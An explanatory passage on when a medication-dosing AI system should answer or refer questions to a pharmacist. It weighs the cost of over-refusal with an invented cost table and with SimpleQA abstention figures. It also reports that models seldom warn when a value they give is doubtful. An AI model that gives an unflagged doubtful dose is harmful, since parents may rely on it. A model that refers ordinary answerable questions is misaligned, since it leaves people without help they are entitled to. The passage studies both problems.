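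Giving a doubtful number with a warning is a weak alternative to reporting that the extraction failed. Models rarely add such a warning unprompted. Of 5,111 responses that Sethi and colleagues labelled, only one gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable. Even if the warning is clear, a worried parent may use the number.

### The cost of refusing too often

A system that refuses every question never gives a wrong dose but is useless. Here is an invented comparison for 1,000 questions, with an overall error rate of 3% and a penalty of 50 for each wrong dose and 1 for each referral.

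| Policy | Wrong answers | Referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 30 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answer 800 questions chosen at random | 24 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Answer the 800 questions with the best evidence | 8 | 200 | 600 |

Two of the policies refer 200 questions each, but the last does much better because the questions it refers include 22 of the 30 errors. If the system's checks can't separate good answers from bad ones, referring every question is the better choice in this example.

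OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without web access, show that a model that abstains more often can give far fewer wrong answers while losing few correct ones. The small model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly. Its successor, GPT-5 Thinking Mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, so it apparently declined to answer about half.

Even so, more than half of the newer model's attempted answers were wrong. With the penalties used here, the total penalty for 100 questions would be 3,751 with o4-mini, 1,352 with the newer model and 100 with a referral every time. A model that abstains more often isn't necessarily safe to rely on when it does answer.

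Every tool call in the status line experiment failed, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have scored perfectly. Sethi and colleagues did not measure how often the instruction makes a model reject a usable value. A builder who adopts it should test it on intact tables as well as damaged ones, and count the correct doses that the model withholds.

Too many false alarms can also undermine the safeguard. If a pharmacist checks 50 referred doses and finds nothing wrong, they may check the next one less carefully. Parents may stop using the system and search the web instead, where the dose they find could be for a different strength of the medicine.

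Making each referral quicker helps more than loosening the threshold. The system can send the pharmacist an image of the original row and its headings, with the doubtful cell marked, so that the pharmacist can settle the question at a glance. If this halves the time a referral takes, the highest error risk at which the system should answer automatically falls from 2% to 1%, and it should refer more questions.
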